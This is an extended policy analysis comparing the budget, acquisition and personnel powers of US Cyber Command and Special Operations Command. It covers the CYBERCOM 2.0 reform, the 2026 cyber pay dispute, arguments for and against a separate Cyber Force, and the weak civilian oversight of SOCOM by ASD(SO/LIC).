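Congress gave Cyber Command about $2.7 billion for fiscal 2025 in three accounts: $1.6 billion for operations and maintenance, $1.0 billion for research and development, and $109.7 million for procurement. The procurement figure is small partly because the command needs fewer finished machines than SOCOM and spends far more on development.

For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon requested about $2.6 billion for Cyber Command, including $1.3 billion for the Cyber Mission Force and $314 million for the command's headquarters. This was about half of its $5.4 billion request for cyberspace operations. Most of the other half was for the services, the NSA and other defense agencies, so a large part of the military's cyber spending remains outside the command.

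Rudd gives a higher figure of nearly $4 billion for the money under enhanced budget control, but does not break it down. Some of the difference may be growth, and some may be money that Cyber Command directs but that appears in other organisations' budgets.

Even with control over a budget, the command still depends on Congress's timetable. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that in fiscal 2025 the military spent an entire year under a continuing resolution for the first time. Such a resolution is a temporary measure that largely extends the previous year's funding and usually restricts new programmes, so the command may have to wait months for permission to start paying for a tool that a team needs within days.

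### People remain with the services

Congress has been much slower to transfer authority over personnel to Cyber Command. Its commander may monitor promotions and coordinate with the military departments on assignments, training and special pay, as SOCOM's commander does. When Congress wanted to go further, it generally instructed the services instead of giving the command more power.

In December 2022 Congress ordered the Pentagon to plan how to fix shortages in the Cyber Mission Force. It told officials to consider, among other options, copying the arrangements that SOCOM and the services had developed for managing special operations careers. A year later it told the Secretary of Defense to ensure that the services fully train people before sending them to Cyber Command. It also called for the military departments to require the same length of service in the most important jobs, and for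 people to be able to serve consecutive tours in the same unit without harming their chances of promotion.

In the 2023 law, Congress gave Cyber Command two ways to add skilled people without asking a service for more troops. The law set up a three-year trial, which could be made permanent, in which the command hires contractors for critical jobs in its teams. It also required a plan for employing more civilians.

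### The two commands compared

The table sets out the main powers of the two commands as they stood in 2026.

| | Special Operations Command | Cyber Command |
|---|---|---|
| People | Services recruit, pay and promote; commander monitors and coordinates | The same |
| Money | Commander prepares the budget and controls spending under MFP-11 | Commander plans and controls spending for the Cyber Mission Force, except pay and service-provided facilities |
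| Buying | Commander has head-of-agency powers in the command's main law | Buying power comes from a separate law; services still manage the main shared systems |
| Training | Trains assigned forces and runs specialised courses | The same, and sets joint cyber training standards |
| Default command of missions | Regional commander | No regional default since 2017; directing cyber operations is the principal mission |
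| Civilian supervisor | ASD(SO/LIC) | Principal Cyber Advisor, who is also the assistant secretary for cyber policy |

SOCOM has stronger powers to build its forces than Cyber Command does, but a narrower legal role in operations. The civilians who supervise the two commands have similar powers, and neither is in the operational chain of command. The Principal Cyber Advisor supervises Cyber Command's administration and support, including its readiness, organisation and special equipment, but the law excludes operational matters from that supervision.

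### The precedent of Joint Forces Command

Like SOCOM, Joint Forces Command had power to buy equipment before Cyber Command did. Congress provided for this limited acquisition authority in November 2003. In principle, it could let the command turn a successful experiment into equipment without waiting for a service to adopt the idea.

The law called for authority to be delegated to the commander, whereas the laws for SOCOM and Cyber Command assign responsibilities directly to their commanders. Congress amended the delegation law in 2006 and 2008, then repealed it in August 2018.

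The repeal is weak evidence about whether the authority worked, because the command that held it no longer existed. The precedent is more useful for showing what Joint Forces Command lacked. It had a general interest in making the services' equipment work together, but no specialised force like the SEALs or the cyber teams. SOCOM and Cyber Command each serve a definite group of users with unusual needs, and each eventually gained control of a budget to go with its purchasing authority. Both features probably made their authority easier to defend and harder for Congress to let lapse.

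### The 2026 and 2027 defense acts

In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds, who chairs the Senate's subcommittee on cybersecurity, introduced a bill to make the law governing Cyber Command more like SOCOM's. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2601* (2025) would have moved enhanced budget control into section 167b, with nearly the same wording as the 2021 law and the same exclusions for pay and facilities. This would have placed the budget authority alongside the command's other permanent duties, but it would have given the commander little new power because section 1507 is already binding.

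The bill's new provision, closely modelled on SOCOM's, required the commander and the military departments to consult each other about money for reservists in the Cyber Mission Force.

S. 2601 did not pass as a separate bill. PolicySoup's *S. 2601 (119th)* lists it as still in committee, while LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB2601* links it to the Senate's version of the 2026 defense act. The final act, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025, covered the same subject. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), section 1501 requires the commander to establish processes for planning, programming and coordinating the Cyber Mission Force's budget. As described there, the section is narrower than S. 2601, which would have restated the commander's direct control of the money.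 The act also ordered a study of how to organise and train reservists who serve in the force.

Another provision bars the Pentagon from using funds to "reduce or diminish" the commander's responsibilities, authorities or organisational oversight. The Record's *Trump signs defense bill allocating millions for Cyber Command* reads this mainly as protecting the dual-hat arrangement, but the wording is broad enough to cover budget and buying powers too. The act also added a review of spending on artificial intelligence to the regular reports on the commander's budget control.

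The defense act for fiscal 2027 was not yet law in early December 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version, S. 4784, on 5 June, according to Ripon Advance's *Rounds cheers committee passage of 2027 NDAA* (2026). A House Armed Services subcommittee's draft would change how the Pentagon plans and budgets for software, which could affect Cyber Command because it buys so much software. The draft also called for a review of who is responsible for cybersecurity across the department.

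Congress also had not agreed by late November on defense appropriations for the fiscal year that began in October (Beinart, 2026, *Coons*). An amendment to create a separate Cyber Force, which would have been a more fundamental change, had narrowly failed in June (Novelly, 2026, *Push for new Cyber Force service branch narrowly fails in the Senate*).

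## Can Cyber Command do both jobs, or is a separate cyber service needed?

Cyber Command directs operations and uses its budget powers to pay for much of its teams' training and equipment, but it still cannot keep a skilled operator in a job if that person's service decides to move them. The dispute over a separate cyber service is mainly about whether the Pentagon can fix this problem while the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps still control the personnel. The Pentagon is trying to fix it with a reform called CYBERCOM 2.0. In late 2026 the reform was about a year old, and there was little evidence of whether it worked.

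### How a team loses a skilled operator

The Navy may overlook a recruit who taught herself to program, or may put her talent to another use. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral, told reporters in June 2026 that the services' recruiters care about push-ups rather than whether recruits can code, and that the Navy steers those with the best test scores into nuclear power. The transcript, FDD (2026), comes from his employer, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute that has long argued for a cyber service.

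Suppose a sailor joins a cyber team. The Navy teaches her the initial skills, to a standard that Cyber Command sets, and the command pays for her advanced training. After three years, the Navy moves her to an unrelated job. The Department of War's public summary of CYBERCOM 2.0 describes careers that went this way. The operators' skills faded, and many left the military for better-paid jobs at private companies.

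How much the team loses depends on how long she took to become useful. If she needed a year to qualify for its hardest work, the command got two years of that work from her. A second three-year tour would have raised the total to five years without repeating the training. Instead, the Navy sends a replacement who needs the same training.

This can leave teams across the force with enough people but too few experts. Montgomery used to say that the services supplied too few people, until someone from the NSA told him the shortfall was smaller than he implied. He now says the shortage is of "masters", the most skilled of three grades.

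Cyber Command's budget covers the middle of this career, when the operator is training and working on a team, while the Navy controls the beginning and the end. Joshua Stiefel, who spent almost seven years on the staff of the House Armed Services Committee, says the commander has had authority since 2017 to oversee incentive pay and assignments in the Cyber Mission Force. But the commander must coordinate with the service chiefs to use that authority, and Stiefel says this requirement has made it unusable.

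### The pay dispute of October 2026

Until 2026 each service set its own extra pay for cyber skills, so two people with the same qualifications could work side by side and earn different amounts. Montgomery thinks troops resent that difference more than low pay.

In June the Pentagon announced a common scheme, Cyber Mastery Incentive Pay, as part of CYBERCOM 2.0. It pays people in five jobs for reaching basic, senior and master levels, and pays extra for special duties. It was due to replace the services' own schemes on 1 October. But Lawrence (2026) reported in *Pentagon averts cyber pay cuts — for now — with one-year C-MIP ‘transition plan’* that some troops stood to lose between $100 and $1,000 a month. For most of the five jobs, the new scheme's basic and senior rates were lower than those in the Army's existing scheme.

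The Pentagon postponed the cuts in a memo on the day the new scheme took effect. Until 30 September 2027, troops who qualify for the new pay can receive whichever amount is higher. The Pentagon said that more than 21 per cent of the Cyber Mission Force had earned higher qualifications since June and would get a raise. It refused to give a detailed breakdown, citing security, so outsiders cannot tell how many people would have lost money.

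The episode shows that the Pentagon's leaders can impose a common standard on the services, at least on paper. But Cyber Command still does not control the pay. The service secretaries have to submit revised plans through the Pentagon's cyber policy office by January 2027, and the Pentagon's personnel office approves them. A separate service would have a single pay scale, but it would face much the same dispute when people first arrived from four services with different bonuses.

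### The evidence on readiness

Each service contributed a set number of people to the Pentagon's first 133 cyber teams, and those people then went through standard training, according to Maher (2025), in *Pentagon revising cyber mission force generation*. The Pentagon completed the teams in 2018, but GAO reported in 2019 that many no longer had all the trained people they needed. According to DefenseScoop, GAO has also warned that rotating people frequently can be expensive for taxpayers because training for some roles is long and costly.

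General Haugh, then the commander, said in 2024 that readiness was improving now that the command had full control of its teams' budget. He gave examples but no figures. Apart from the command's extra spending on advanced training, the changes he praised came mostly from the services. The Army had begun to pay people for cyber qualifications, apparently through the same scheme that the Pentagon nearly cut two years later. The Air Force had brought back warrant officers, who are technical specialists, for the first time in more than 50 years. The Navy had created its first enlisted specialty dedicated to cyber, but only because Congress forced it to. It did this in the summer of 2023, before the command had its full budget powers. These examples are stronger evidence for the effect of pressure on the services than for the effect of budget control.

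GAO's *DOD Cyberspace Operations* (2025) counted 434 organisations conducting cyber operations at the end of 2024, with 60,763 military and civilian personnel and 9,501 contractors. Another 70 supported them with budgeting, policy, personnel or training. The Pentagon had no ready list, so the auditors sent questions to 134 organisations, all of which replied, and then found 360 more. They asked officials to check the results several times.

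Only 81 of the 434 organisations belonged to Cyber Command's structure, and these had about a quarter of the personnel and two-thirds of the contractors. The services kept about 75 per cent of the organisations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Watchdog Says Military Can Make Cyber Ops More Efficient*, and many of these run or protect a service's own networks. Even complete control over the Cyber Mission Force would therefore leave most of the military's cyber workforce outside the command.

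The count is probably too low. For example, GAO left out more than 3,000 Navy positions on ships because those sailors belong to the ship rather than to a cyber organisation. The count also didn't measure people's skills. GAO found possible duplication, including separate courses in each service for analysts who defend networks. It recommended that the Pentagon consider combining similar courses, and the Pentagon agreed.

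### CYBERCOM 2.0

CYBERCOM 2.0 grew partly out of a study that Congress ordered in the defense act for fiscal 2023. Haugh said the options ranged from keeping the existing system to creating a separate service, with some hybrid in between. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, approved a plan that keeps the services in charge of their people but gives the command more say. The Pentagon announced the plan on 6 November 2025.

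Under this plan, the Navy operator would take an aptitude test for cyber work. She could stay on her team for a longer tour, move to one of the Navy's own cyber units, and later train others. Her team would alternate between missions and periods of training and recovery. Three new organisations support the changes. One places liaison officers in every service to help find and keep talented people, another provides advanced training, and the third develops tools and tactics with industry and universities.

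Katherine Sutton, the Assistant Secretary of War for Cyber Policy, oversees the work. She told a Senate subcommittee in January that it involved 97 tasks and 17 organisations within the department, but gave no completion dates (Sutton, 2026, *Written Testimony of the Honorable Katherine E. Sutton*). She promised the commander "increased influence" over the management of talent and "appropriate input" into how the services recruit, train and equip cyber forces, but neither phrase means that the commander can overrule a service that wants to take back one of its sailors.

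Stiefel made this objection soon after the announcement, arguing in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can the Latest Plan for CYBERCOM Stave Off Calls* that service chiefs have "absolute control" over their own people and win every clash with a combatant commander. He also saw much of the plan as repeating efforts from 2017 and 2019. Sutton's role may make this attempt different, because she acts on the Secretary's instructions and the Secretary can overrule a service chief. But the plan then depends on how much attention each Secretary gives it.

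Special Operations Command's 2020 review found that commanders had pulled experienced leaders out of units that were supposed to be training. Cyber Command will face the same temptation during its new training periods, because the officer who wants to protect that training also runs the missions that need the people.

By late 2026 the plan had produced a transitional version of the common pay scheme and another announcement. In that announcement, on 7 August, Hegseth called CYBERCOM 2.0 the largest transformation of the command and its forces in more than 16 years and promised to replace outdated ways of managing talent, according to *Pete Hegseth Unveils Cybercom 2.0* (2026). The department intends to judge the plan by retention in critical jobs, how quickly new tools reach the teams, and readiness. It will be some years before retention shows whether longer tours work, because people who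 began one in 2026 will not decide whether to stay until then.

### The case for strengthening the command

Supporters of the present arrangement can argue that critics are judging it on evidence from before its main powers took effect. The first full budget that Cyber Command prepared for its teams was for fiscal 2024, but the study behind CYBERCOM 2.0 examined the system as it stood in fiscal 2023. Special Operations Command took five years after its founding law to gain control of its whole budget, so judging that model in its second year would probably have been unfair.

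The present arrangement also keeps the people who write cyber tools close to the people who use them, which matters because the tools go out of date quickly. A separate service could put another organisation, with its own priorities, between the two groups.

A new service could not take over all cyber work either. Some adversaries now run networks that are not connected to the internet, so the military needs people with cyber skills near the front, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Push for Separate ‘Cyber Force’ Builds, but Questions Remain*. Each service approaches this work differently, so the Army, Navy and Air Force might keep recruiting their own cyber specialists and compete with the new service for them.

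On this view, the remaining gap is narrow. Congress could close it by letting the commander decide how long people stay in the Cyber Mission Force and what bonuses they earn, without needing the service chiefs to agree to each decision. Stiefel argues that this would interfere with the chiefs' legal duty to organise, train and equip their forces, so there is no more authority to give. But creating a Cyber Force would interfere much more, because it would take these people away from the chiefs altogether. If Congress is willing to do that, it could also give the commander control over tour lengths and bonuses.

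Edward Cardon, a retired lieutenant general who led Army Cyber Command, raises a better objection. He credits CYBERCOM 2.0 with taking "a big swing" at the problem, but thinks its logic leads to one officer running operations, building the force and directing the NSA, each of which is a huge job by itself.

### Whether special operations are a good model

The case for strengthening Cyber Command relies on the example of Special Operations Command, whose commander has no more formal power over pay and promotion than Cyber Command's does. A common objection is that special operations units already had established careers inside the services. A SEAL who leaves one team will often join another, so the Navy's normal reassignment system tends to keep those skills in use. But people with cyber skills are scattered across the services, and private companies want to hire them.

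The evidence partly supports this. The Navy had no enlisted specialty for cyber until 2023, five years after the Pentagon completed the first 133 cyber teams. GAO's report lists ten kinds of unit that the teams belong to administratively, including Army intelligence battalions, Air Force squadrons and Navy "strike activities". An operator's prospects can depend heavily on which service she joined.

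But the scattering of cyber talent is a weaker objection now than it was in 2018, because the services have created cyber careers. The Army has a cyber branch, and the Navy specialty and the Air Force's warrant officers followed. Special operations careers were also less secure than the comparison suggests. The Navy once tried to move the SEALs into the reserves, and in 2022 Congress was still asking whether special operations personnel had enough chances of promotion.

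Private companies compete for cyber staff, but this may not be the main reason people leave. Montgomery said that Stiefel had interviewed scores of people for the commission the two worked on, and that money mattered less to them than frustration with how the government organises cyber work. The interviewees may not be typical of everyone who left, and the commission was planning a new service, so its members had some reason to notice complaints about the old system. Still, the finding fits the Department of War's own account, in which operators weighed a private offer against a job unrelated to cyber. Even if a service can't match every salary, it can let its best programmers stay in cyber work.

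More fundamentally, a budget that excludes personnel pay and careers gives Cyber Command less than the same sort of budget gave Special Operations Command. Special Operations Command mainly needed its own budget to get equipment that the services had neglected. In cyber operations, much of the capability comes from the people themselves. Cardon pointed out that as an Army division commander he was given his equipment, whereas a cyber commander may have to develop it and needs people with the skill to do so. The new pay scheme includes "capabilities developer" as one of its five jobs.

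### The case for a Cyber Force

A Cyber Force would be a military service that recruits, trains and equips people for cyber operations, while Cyber Command continues to use them. Erica Lonergan, a professor at Columbia University, and Montgomery have argued for one for years. In *The US military is not organized for cyber war* (2026), they argue that every existing service has a core mission that properly comes first. The Navy has to build fleets and the Air Force has to win control of the air, so cyber is never any service's top priority. The head of a Cyber Force would have no other mission to put ahead of it.

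This proposal would restore the division of labour that applies to most of the armed forces, with the commander again mainly using forces rather than building them. It would also undo much of what Congress has done since 2015, because the new service would take over most of the work that makes Cyber Command resemble a service. Supporters do not see this as a criticism of the command. Montgomery says the strongest opponents are former commanders and deputies who, he thinks, take the idea personally, although it is aimed at the services.

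If the operator in the Navy example belonged to a separate cyber service, the service that promoted her would need her cyber skills for its main purpose. She could spend her career in cyber jobs and rise without moving into general management, and nobody would have to persuade the Navy to give her up.

Supporters of a separate service often compare cyber with air and space. The Army controlled most military aviation before the Air Force existed, and the Air Force managed space before the Space Force did. Supporters argue that both parent services neglected the newer field, as four services now neglect cyber. The comparison works well for how services set priorities but less well for how to divide responsibilities, because every service depends on computer networks, while aircraft and satellites are fairly easy to assign to one. FDD's *Building the Future US Cyber Force* (2025) reflects this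 by leaving the running and securing of the Pentagon's networks outside its proposed service's core mission.

A separate service also would not guarantee time to train. The Army builds forces for others to use, yet it has deployed its units at a pace it called unsustainable. Montgomery hopes about 80 per cent of a Cyber Force's operators would be on operations at any time, with 10 per cent in training and 10 per cent teaching or recruiting. He stressed that the numbers were rough, but they would leave little time for the long training that masters need.

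### The June 2026 blueprint

The most detailed plan for a Cyber Force comes from a commission that FDD and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington research institute, ran together for ten months. Stiefel and Cardon led the commission of nearly 20 people, many of them former military officials. Its summary report, published on 3 June 2026, appeared under the name of the CSIS Commission on U.S. Cyber Force Generation.

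The commission assumed that the President had ordered a Cyber Force and worked out how to build it, without asking whether the country needs one. Its report therefore shows what a new service might look like, but it isn't independent evidence that one would do better than Cyber Command.

The proposed force would handle offensive and defensive operations but would not run military networks day to day. According to *Creating a separate Cyber Force would require $10 billion* (Stassis, 2026), it would need at least 20,000 people on active duty, 3,500 to 5,000 in the National Guard and 6,000 civilians. Everyone in uniform would be a commissioned or warrant officer. Stiefel says this is meant to recognise the skill of enlisted troops, since anyone who completes the training has earned a warrant officer's rank. He compares the mix to the Army's special operations helicopter regiment, whose pilots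 are all commissioned or warrant officers.

The members did not agree on where to put the force. Placing it in the Department of the Army would be quicker because an existing bureaucracy could support it, but the force might get less attention there than in its own department.

The commission estimated an initial budget of $10 billion to $11 billion for a separate cyber service. Stiefel says this is "really not new money". The Pentagon's 2027 request already contained $7.7 billion for cyber operations, and most of the rest would pay people the services already employ. Stiefel's view is probably too optimistic, because part of the $7.7 billion goes to other organisations, such as the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, which would presumably still need it.

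Staffing raises a similar doubt. At the end of 2024, the organisations in Cyber Command's structure had 14,542 military and civilian personnel, by GAO's count. The new force would have at least 26,000, excluding the National Guard, so more than 11,000 would have to come from elsewhere. Some could come from units that the services keep for themselves, but the services might then want to replace those people.

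The commission expects the force to reach an initial operating capability within 12 to 18 months without disrupting current operations, MeriTalk reported. Montgomery recalled the first head of the Space Force saying that he was its only employee for several weeks. Montgomery blames poor planning at the start for the Space Force's later budget swings, a 5 per cent fall in one year and a 77 per cent rise in the next. The commission wrote its plan partly to avoid a repeat. But Special Operations Command took years to gain its full powers, even though it did not have to create new ranks, recruiters and careers.

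### Governance first

Justin Hardy, a submarine officer who worked at Cyber Command, accepts that the services have done badly at building cyber forces, but he thinks a new service is the wrong place to start. Hardy (2026) argues in *Before a Cyber Force, Fix Cyber Governance* that the deeper problem is that nobody has authority over all of cyber, so nobody can be held responsible when it fails.

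Hardy was used to a submarine force in which commanders gave orders and crews carried them out. At Cyber Command, even routine orders required consultation with the organisations that would receive them. Staff circulated drafts and negotiated the wording, and senior officers stepped in when they couldn't agree. Hardy found each consultation reasonable and thought some improved the result, but together they convinced him that the command mostly coordinated other people's work.

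The strongest support for Hardy's view is a dispute between two civilian officials at the Pentagon. The Record's *Cyber Force not included in Senate defense policy roadmap* reports that the assistant secretary for cyber policy and the chief information officer, who is responsible for the department's networks, disagree about what counts as a cyber operation and therefore about who is in charge. A Cyber Force would not settle that dispute, because under the commission's plan the services would still run their networks, Cyber Command would run operations, and the new service would be one more organisation to consult.

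But Hardy's own example weakens his case for putting governance first. He admires Hyman Rickover, the admiral who founded the nuclear Navy, because Rickover's programme controlled its reactors, training, suppliers and money. Those are mostly powers to build a force, closer to what a Cyber Force would have than to what clearer responsibilities among civilians would provide. Montgomery's complaint that the Navy sends its best recruits into nuclear power also weakens that case, because it shows that the Navy can look after a difficult technical profession when its own ships depend on it.

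Clearer authority at the top would help most with networks, where several organisations have a real claim to authority. It would help less when a service wants to reassign a cyber operator, unless whoever gained the authority could also block the reassignment.

### The vote in the Senate

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 14 to 13 to reject an amendment by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, that would have created a Cyber Force within the Department of the Army. Nine Democrats and four Republicans supported it, while four Democrats and ten Republicans opposed it, Novelly reported.

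The main argument against the amendment was its timing. Congress had already asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science and technology, to study a separate service. Senator Rounds, the cybersecurity subcommittee's chairman, said he was "not sure this is the right time" and also cited how artificial intelligence is changing cybersecurity. The study's committee had held its first meeting in November 2025. *Organizational Models for the Cyber Forces of the U.S. Armed Forces* (2025), the National Academies' agenda for the meeting, lists Stiefel and Haugh as speakers. The Record expected the study to finish by the end of 2026.

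The committee's bill instead orders an independent review of whether Cyber Command has the organisation and resources for its growing responsibilities. It also addresses part of Hardy's complaint. Two years after the bill becomes law, a new Under Secretary of Defense for Cyber, Information, and Networks would take over the two roles now in dispute, chief information officer and Principal Cyber Advisor.

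Neither change is law yet. On 14 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 in favor of beginning to consider the bill, but the vote failed because it needed a three-fifths majority (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress*, 2026). Gillibrand's office says she will keep pressing for a Cyber Force.

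## Who checks a commander who both builds and uses forces?

The commander of Special Operations Command (SOCOM) answers to the Secretary of Defense, gets money from Congress and depends on the services for people. A civilian, the Assistant Secretary of Defense for Special Operations and Low-Intensity Conflict, also supervises how the command prepares its forces. This official is meant to resemble the secretary of a military department, but in mid-2026 the office had no power to buy equipment and only two positions at the Pentagon for monitoring what SOCOM bought.

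The law creates this gap. In a military department, a civilian secretary is the head of agency, with authority to contract and buy, and directs the department's acquisition executive. In SOCOM, a serving general or admiral holds both powers. GAO compared the positions in its June 2026 review and found that ASD(SO/LIC) has a role in organising, training and equipping forces but neither of these powers. SOCOM's commander always holds the buying power and sometimes commands missions too, while the Army's Chief of Staff, also a serving officer, does neither.

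### Three lines of authority

| Line of authority | Route | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | President → Secretary of Defense → regional commander, or SOCOM's commander if so ordered | Missions |
| Special operations administration | President → Secretary of Defense → ASD(SO/LIC) → SOCOM's commander | Readiness and organisation of the forces, special equipment and resources, civilian staff |
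| Service administration | President → Secretary of Defense → secretary of the Army, Navy or Air Force | Military pay and promotion, common equipment |

If SOCOM's commander leads a raid that fails because a new boat breaks down, ASD(SO/LIC) can ask why the command thought the boat and its crew were ready, but has no authority over the decision to launch. Only the Secretary of Defense and the President can hold the commander responsible for both the preparation and the launch. The Secretary also oversees every other command and the three military departments, and so has little time to examine a single equipment failure.

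The law is also unclear about who oversees equipment purchases. The U.S. Code places the commander's work on budgets, training and requirements under the authority of ASD(SO/LIC). Its paragraph on contracting makes the commander subject to the Secretary of Defense and does not mention the assistant secretary. But the definition of the administrative chain includes "resources and equipment". An assistant secretary can therefore claim a say in what SOCOM buys, while a commander can argue that Congress gave that power to the commander.

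### Money, auditors and people

Congress controls SOCOM's money, and the Senate confirms its commander. In 2019 Congress also ordered the Pentagon to set up procedures for telling the congressional defense committees about incidents, reprimands and awards involving special operations personnel. SOCOM cannot use its founding law to avoid the intelligence committees, because that law does not authorise any activity that would require notice to them if done as intelligence work.

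These powers are strong but work best on large matters. Congress can refuse to pay for an aircraft fleet, but it can't closely follow all of SOCOM's 80-plus programmes, most of which are too small to trigger the cost warnings that apply to major weapons.

The inspector general that Congress required in 1987 looks at purchases in more detail, but conducts internal audits as part of the commander's own staff, and so is better placed to catch a dishonest contracting officer than to challenge the commander. The Department of War's *Office of the Secretary of War Organizational Structure* also shows a Pentagon inspector general and a director of weapons testing, both outside the command. GAO is more independent still, because it works for Congress.

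The services check the command by controlling its members' careers. A commander who wants a new unit can buy its equipment, but needs a service to recruit and promote its people. This limits how fast the command can grow, but gives the services much less say over how the commander uses the people and equipment the command already has.

### The first assistant secretary

Congress created the post of assistant secretary of defense for special operations and low-intensity conflict, or ASD(SO/LIC), in 1986, partly to provide a civilian check. Close civilian oversight came first on Senator Cohen's list of aims for the law. Congress also wanted another advocate for special operations in budget disputes. Filling the post took so long that Congress had to pass a second law.

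Congress had meant the Pentagon to use one of its existing assistant secretaries, but the Pentagon expected an additional one, and Congress gave way. According to Boykin, other assistant secretaries were then reluctant to hand over responsibilities to the new office. The Pentagon eventually nominated Kenneth Bergquist, who had openly opposed the law, and the Senate rejected him. In the meantime the job went to another opponent, Larry Ropka, an assistant to Richard Armitage.

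In December 1987 Congress ordered the Secretary of the Army to do the job until the Senate confirmed a civilian for it. John Marsh, the Army secretary, ran both the Army and the new office for nine months, and told Boykin that "every day was a turf battle." He moved the office from Rosslyn, Virginia, into the Pentagon and got its charter approved.

Charles Whitehouse, a retired ambassador, became the first permanent holder of the office in 1988. Boykin puts the delay at nearly 18 months after the law passed, but it seems to have been longer, because Marsh's nine months could not have begun before December 1987.

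Marsh's experience supports the argument that this official needs the rank of a service secretary. He already had that rank, and he made progress where the office had stalled. He also had allies in Congress and believed in the law, so rank was probably only part of the reason for his progress.

### Three decades of reorganisation

For its first 30 years, the office of the ASD(SO/LIC) supervised special operations without being formally in the chain of command. In December 2016, Congress placed the ASD(SO/LIC) between the Secretary of Defense and SOCOM's commander for administrative matters. The negotiators who wrote the law described the role as "service secretary-like".

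The Pentagon was slow to carry this out. On 18 November 2020 Acting Secretary of Defense Christopher Miller, a former Green Beret, ordered the office to report directly to him. The Department of Defense's *Development of an Implementation Plan for a Direct Reporting Assistant Secretary* records that his order also removed it from the organisation of the Under Secretary for Policy. Miller expected the change to speed up decisions and the flow of information. He also thought the official should be an under secretary, one rank higher, but he lacked the authority to make that change, according to the transcript in the Department of Defense's *Acting SECDEF Announces OSD Changes at Fort Bragg, NC*.

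The arrangement lasted less than six months. On 5 May 2021 Lloyd Austin, President Biden's Secretary of Defense, returned the office to the policy organisation. The assistant secretary then worked under an under secretary on policy but still reported directly to the Secretary on SOCOM's administration, according to the announcement reproduced in Small Wars Journal's *DOD Optimizes Organizational Role of the Assistant Secretary of Defense* (2021).

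This seems to have caused confusion. By 2024 the office sometimes had little influence over its own hiring, office space and computers because others in the Pentagon did not understand its role, according to GAO findings reported in *The Pentagon brings back World War II-era OSS for special operations missions* (Roza, 2026). In 2020 Mark Mitchell, who had held the post in an acting capacity, and Doug Livermore wrote in War on the Rocks that the office's relationship with SOCOM had "always suffered varying degrees of dysfunction".

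In December 2024 Congress gave the Pentagon a year to establish the office fully, including rules about which decision-making meetings it could join. When GAO published its review in June 2026, six months after the deadline, the office and SOCOM still had not agreed on rules for the office's access to acquisition meetings and information.

Turnover weakened the office. Thirteen people held the post between 2017 and GAO's review, an average of less than nine months each. In 2025 two acting officials, Colby Jenkins and Richard Tilley, ran the office before the Senate confirmed Derrick Anderson in December. A new assistant secretary has to learn which programmes are in trouble, and many of Anderson's predecessors probably left soon after learning this.

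### A refused briefing and a missed meeting

GAO's review gives two examples of how ASD(SO/LIC)'s office could lose track of what SOCOM was buying, both involving programmes the office had marked for special attention. In 2022 the office told SOCOM that it expected to receive regular reports on these programmes and to take part in updates with the military departments and other organisations.

In February 2025 the office's staff asked to attend a briefing for SOCOM's acquisition executive about one of these programmes, but the executive refused. SOCOM officials said they had split the monthly review into two parts, with only the acquisition executive and the senior programme managers attending the second. They said they had invited the office to the first part and given it the same information as before.

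In November 2025 SOCOM held a two-day meeting with contractors and others about problems with Armed Overwatch, the light attack aircraft that was almost three years late. The office learned about the meeting only afterwards. SOCOM officials said the acquisition executive had preferred a closed discussion because the talks with contractors were sensitive.

Both explanations are plausible. Managers may speak more frankly without outsiders present, and a contractor may not want to discuss its failures in front of a large audience. But in a military department, the acquisition executive works for the civilian secretary, who could insist on attending. ASD(SO/LIC) does not direct SOCOM's acquisition executive and had to ask to attend. Its absence mattered most at these meetings because they covered programmes the office had singled out for closer supervision.

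A Pentagon directive entitles the office to the information it needs but does not explain how the office should get it. SOCOM's two main acquisition policies mention the office only in an appendix about security.

SOCOM's online portal was a poor substitute for attending meetings because its data were often out of date, and the office's staff worked far from the programmes.

Better access would not have solved the staffing problem. The two people at the Pentagon who monitored SOCOM's purchases concentrated on the six special-interest programmes and followed five more through monthly slides. Together these were 11 of more than 80 unclassified programmes, or less than 15 per cent.

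The percentage may understate the coverage, because the office chose programmes that it, Congress or the Pentagon's weapons testers were worried about, and those may account for a larger share of the money. But two people following 11 programmes have little time for independent work. In 2023 the office said it wanted to monitor programmes more actively and make its own cost estimates, which would let it test SOCOM's figures instead of relying on them, but it lacked the staff. In January 2026 an official told GAO that there were no plans to add to the two positions.

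The office did expand elsewhere in February 2026, when it added a second deputy assistant secretary, for special operations analysis, resources and capabilities. Carmella Teeter, who holds the post, is also chief technology officer for special operations and sets technical priorities for SOCOM to follow, according to her office's profile, *Ms. Carmella Teeter*. This gives the civilians more influence over what SOCOM develops, but it also means that the official responsible for analysing SOCOM's choices helps to make some of them.

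GAO recommended that ASD(SO/LIC) and SOCOM write down which meetings the office may attend and what information it may see, and the Pentagon agreed. A review to settle how the office would supervise and support SOCOM had begun in January and was due to finish in June 2026.

The Pentagon does not appear to have announced the review's completion by early December. The Department of War's *Top Special Ops Civilian Recounts Successes, Lays Out Vision for Future* (2026) describes Anderson's closing speech at a special operations convention in Tampa in May. Military Embedded Systems reported that he was running a series of 90-day projects with SOCOM to clarify responsibilities. Later projects were still to deal with how the two organisations handle resources and how to design their future staffs, so some of the most important questions were still open a month before the review was due.

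### The return of the Office of Strategic Services

On 2 November 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, signed a memo that raised the office's status and renamed it the Office of Strategic Services, the name of the organisation that carried out espionage and sabotage during the Second World War. The memo gives the assistant secretary equal standing with the service secretaries and assigns the office 75 more civilians, 25 service members and $45 million a year.

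As Roza explains, Hegseth can move the staff and money himself and tell the services to give special operations more support. But he needs Congress to make the new name official or to turn the assistant secretary into an under secretary. *The civilian office overseeing special operations forces could get $45 million budget* (Myers, 2026) also reports that the changes depend on support from Congress. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, and many of them are highly critical of Hegseth.

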